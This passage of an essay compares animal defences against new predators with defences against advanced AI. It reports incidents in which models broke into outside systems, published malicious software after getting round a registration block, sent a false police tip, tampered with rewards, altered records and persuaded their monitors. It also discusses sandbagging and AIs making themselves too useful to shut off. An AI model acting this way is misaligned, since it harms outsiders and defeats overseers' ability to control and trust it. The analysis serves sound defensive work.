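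Better monitoring that halves the chance of missing the attack would also save 500, so the calculation alone does not favour the barrier. If the two work independently, using both would save 750. But the estimate for monitoring is probably less reliable, because testers can only measure how well it recognises attacks they have thought of. The estimate for the barrier depends on what the attacker can reach and change. Defenders can often investigate this without knowing the attacker's plan, although they may still get it wrong.

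The fourth premise is therefore right about permanent losses, if it means that defences against them should not depend on recognition alone. It is too strict for losses that people can recover from, because noticing the damage, repairing it and learning from it may take fewer resources than preventing it. People still have to watch a barrier for breaches, as they did with the Hawaiian fences.

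## Which defences carry over to superior AI

People can build versions of the prey's defences to use against AI, but each version depends on assumptions that a better planner might be able to break.

### Limiting reach

Burrowing bettongs survived on islands that cats and foxes had not reached, where they did not need to recognise either predator. The equivalent defence against an AI system is to cut it off from what it would need to do serious harm, such as networks, money and laboratories.

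In October 2026 Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done this only for some of the riskiest cybersecurity tests. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop the kind of behaviour that led to the false police tip. Cutting access protects outsiders while Anthropic finds out whether its monitoring works. It stops behaviour such as Claude's exploitation of flaws in other people's websites, and also behaviour that nobody would have thought to list, such as its use of link-shortening services to get round a length limit.

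A barrier can still fail through a simple mistake. In Anthropic's tests, models attacked real systems through a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic admits that these tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to use a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that connects only to the model, and to check the settings before every evaluation. Testers should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that they find the holes first. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

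Cutting off money is less effective when a free alternative exists. In one of those attacks, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. According to Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, the model needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. To buy the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When those attempts failed, it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. A default-deny rule would have refused the unlisted email service, but it could also have turned away many legitimate users.

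An AI system that designs a dangerous organism still needs someone in a laboratory to make it, and the laboratory can have a person check every request. But an AI system that plans better might disguise the purpose of its requests or persuade someone with access to help.

Limiting a system's reach depends on the defenders finding every route to the outside, including routes through people. Finding them all becomes harder as systems do more useful work, because most useful work needs some access. Even so, this defence has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is credible because the models got out through an open connection.

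### Keeping the attacker off the island

Nobody can currently remove cats or foxes from the Australian mainland, so never releasing them would have been far better. Similar reasoning supports limiting what AI systems can do, pausing their training, and releasing new models in stages. Not building a system is the broadest defence, because a system that doesn't exist cannot use any strategy, however original.

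Pausing development depends on someone deciding in time that a system is too dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, suggested that all leading developers should pause certain research and development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By then, outside evaluators had examined GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude and found no such capabilities, so it was unclear what developers would do if a test found them.

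The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The company responded by pausing a major training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic had no common rule for when to stop. That same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

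Short pauses have been useful. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and ways to cheat. After the summer's incidents, it also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping entirely.

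Releasing a model in stages does not help if the harm comes before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also fails once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can keep a copy. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that openly available models are not far behind those of the leading companies, and that the United States cannot control what other countries release.

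The main objection to pausing is that a careful developer may hand the lead to a careless one. A pause also delays the good a system might do, including finding software flaws before attackers do. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder summarises the letter's argument that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist yet.

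Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain by cooperating. The table gives made-up payoffs for one developer. The last column assumes that if at least one developer continues, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower each developer's payoff by 20, an expected loss of 2.

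| This developer | The other developer | Payoff ignoring disaster | Payoff counting disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Continues | Pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Pauses | Continues | 0 | −2 |
| Continues | Continues | 1 | −1 |

If both developers ignore the disaster, each does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to pause would need penalties because both would want to break it. If they take the disaster into account, each prefers to pause as long as the other does too, so they would mainly need a way to check that the other had paused.

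It is unclear which column describes the real companies. Pachocki's public statements fit the second. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he calls a race at all costs absurd given the stakes. The commercial pressures fit the first, since Fortune (2026) describes companies that want to appear attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers to a more capable product. Verification would help in both cases, and Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. In a New York State Assembly statement (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the developers to agree on a framework among themselves immediately.

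A better planner could undermine a pause by deliberately underperforming in tests, so that developers never see the capability that would make them stop. It could also make itself so useful to one company or government that its owners would refuse to switch it off.

### Caution towards the new

Young reef fish that had lived with danger survived better among predators they had never met, partly because they had stopped waiting to identify a threat before reacting. A developer can similarly stop a system whose behaviour nobody can explain.

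OpenAI has adopted a rule close to this. Help Net Security reports that when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, staff should pause if they remain unsure. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the systems it covers.

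The rule is still narrower than an animal's fear of new things, because somebody has to define the security boundaries in advance. A strange plan that crosses none of them would not raise an alarm. The 30-minute limit also pressures staff to find a harmless explanation, and they may accept a poor one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

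Governments could build a more general warning system that raises an alarm over any large, unexplained change. Since an AI might act through people, the warning system would have to monitor human behaviour as well as AI behaviour. It could use hard-to-fake measures of how people spend money, what they believe and how information spreads. Comparing the results with those from months or years earlier would reveal slow changes that a weekly comparison would miss.

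The comparison with an old baseline is the most useful part of this idea, but societies change quickly for many harmless reasons, so most alarms would be false. It is also unclear how a government should respond if it knows only that public opinion has shifted unexpectedly. The warning could justify an investigation, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a particular AI system. Collecting so much information about people would also be dangerous, especially if an AI system managed the data.

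Developers also pay for false alarms, while much of the harm from a real attack may fall on outsiders. Suppose stopping a training run costs a developer $1 million, while a real attack would cost the developer $5 million and outsiders $50 million. If stopping always prevents the attack, it reduces total expected losses when the chance of a real attack is above about 2%. A developer that counts only its own losses would wait until the chance was above 20%. Making developers liable for harm to outsiders would bring their threshold closer to 2%.

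Sometimes the burden of the stop falls on outsiders instead. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes the head of an email security company who thought the model did not yet need such a restriction, but later models might. Customers who lose a tool this way have reason to oppose the next precautionary stop, even if that one is justified.

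Caution still fails against a plan in which every step looks normal. If something does look odd, an AI system, unlike a fox, can offer an explanation for it.

### Controlled exposure

Conservationists have had mixed results from exposing animals to a limited danger. Crocodiles that became ill from weakened toad bait took fewer toads afterwards, but bettongs that had lived with cats survived no better than others when they met cats elsewhere. Tests, exercises and published incident reports are the AI equivalents, and their results so far are also mixed.

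Anthropic states that its testing before release did not reveal that Claude Mythos 5 might behave as badly as it did in the PyPI incident. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On the real internet, they might have stopped or might have wrongly concluded that it was also a simulation.

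A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In a report quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of knowing it was being tested in all three of a set of extreme scenarios. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real situation. The same model later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Even a trustworthy result from scenarios about murder and fraud might not have predicted the false tip.

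Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of finding it. Ten million runs in ordinary use would produce about 1,000 cases. If the model can recognise tests and behaves well in them, the chance of finding the problem could be close to zero however many tests the developer runs.

Published incident reports let people learn from attacks on others, as fish learn from the alarm cues of an injured neighbour. OpenAI's account of its own models' escape prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and it found some. Without disclosure, outsiders may not know that anything has happened. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations Claude had broken into had noticed before Anthropic told them.

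But readers may learn the wrong lesson from a quick report. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The first search, of about 141,000 records, had also missed an incident from January. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so others can check the new explanation.

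Publication can also help the attacker. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. They recommend studying dangerous AI on a machine with no network connection. Developers could share some details of an incident privately and keep them out of training data, although this would make it harder for other researchers to spot mistakes.

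It is uncertain how far lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, but there is some reason for optimism. Anthropic regards the recent failures as more severe forms of behaviour it had already seen. For instance, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched a computer for users' credentials. People therefore had a warning about the type of failure, but underestimated how severe it could become.

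Experiments can also identify causes of misbehaviour that later systems may share. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several released models. Removing such tasks should help with stronger models too, but Anthropic does not think they are the only cause, and expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

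Lessons about human mistakes probably transfer best. A stronger system can use an open internet connection at least as well as a weaker one, so closing it remains worthwhile. Lessons about how AI systems behave are less reliable, because they depend on the next system failing in a similar way and not waiting to do so until the failure can't be reversed.

### Reserves

A species that lives at several sites can survive the loss of one, unless the same event destroys them all. An organisation's reserves include staff who can work without computers, records kept off the network, and systems that do not share a flaw.

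Generous and colleagues, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. They fear that AI could help an enemy find a way to stop the United States from responding to an attack, and suggest preparing several kinds of weapon without the weaknesses of the present ones. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race, and they doubt that the threat of retaliation would deter an AI system outside human control. However, variety is valuable even without deterrence, and equally so for a hospital's computers or a power grid.

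Their argument also shows why people have to build reserves in advance. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A defender who waits to learn how an attack works may need years to build something that can withstand it.

Using a variety of systems may protect defenders less as AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws. Generous and colleagues estimate that a small team of mathematicians might need a million dollars to develop one long-shot idea for breaking a cipher, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Replacing one system with three different ones may roughly triple the work for an attacker who has to break all three, but that is a small obstacle if AI has made each attempt thousands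 of times cheaper. Defenders' AI systems may also be less varied than they appear, since products from different companies may run on the same underlying model.

Manual operation is more promising because it takes the work out of the attacker's direct reach. But staff who never work by hand will lose the skill, much as the woylies at Perup lost their defences. Practice sessions take time from other work, and a patient attacker could wait until managers cut the sessions to save money.

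Offline records can reveal an attack as well as help people recover from it, because staff can compare them with the live data and look for unexplained differences. But an AI system that prepares the copies could alter the information first, so a person should copy at least some of the records directly from the original source.

### Borrowed recognition

Tammar wallabies can learn about an unfamiliar predator from the reactions of companions that already fear it. People can similarly use AI systems to notice things they would miss, or to read far more records than they could themselves.

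Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it examined most closely. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the tests, so the results do not show how well the monitors would handle a new strategy.

Some of Anthropic's monitors read a model's written reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, without the events that led up to it, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests the model could recognise the evidence that it explained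 away during the incident.

Developers can give one monitor only the model's actions and their results, and give another monitor the model's reasoning as well. The first would be harder to persuade, while the second could still catch a model that wrote down a harmful intention. Monitors from different developers might also share fewer blind spots, although they may have been trained on much of the same text.

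A monitor with the right knowledge may still fail to report what it sees. Anthropic describes case studies of AI agents that altered records, hid changes to software or mislabelled the record of another system's behaviour. It also says that an agent may act against its user's instructions to protect another model. The wallaby example has no good parallel to this, because a wallaby's companions gain nothing by pretending that a fox is harmless.

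People can test a monitor's skill by planting known problems in the records and seeing whether it reports them. But a monitor that recognises the planted problems could report those and ignore the real ones. A monitor is therefore a valuable addition to a barrier, but it would be risky to remove the barrier and rely on the monitor instead. The table shows where each defence is most likely to fail.

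| Defence | What it assumes | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting reach | Defenders have found every route to networks, money, laboratories and people who could help | A badly configured barrier, or misuse of a permitted route |
| Not building or releasing the system | Developers see the danger in time, and their competitors hold back too | Competition, or a system that hides its abilities in tests |
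| Caution towards the new | The attack looks unusual, and someone has the authority to stop it | A plan made of normal steps, or staff who dismiss the alarm |
| Controlled exposure | A system behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, and later systems fail in similar ways | A system that recognises tests or waits for a better chance |
| Reserves | No single attack can reach them all, and people can still use them | A shared weakness, corrupted records or lost skills |
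| Borrowed recognition | The monitor notices what people miss and reports it honestly | A monitor that accepts the other system's reasoning or shares its aims |
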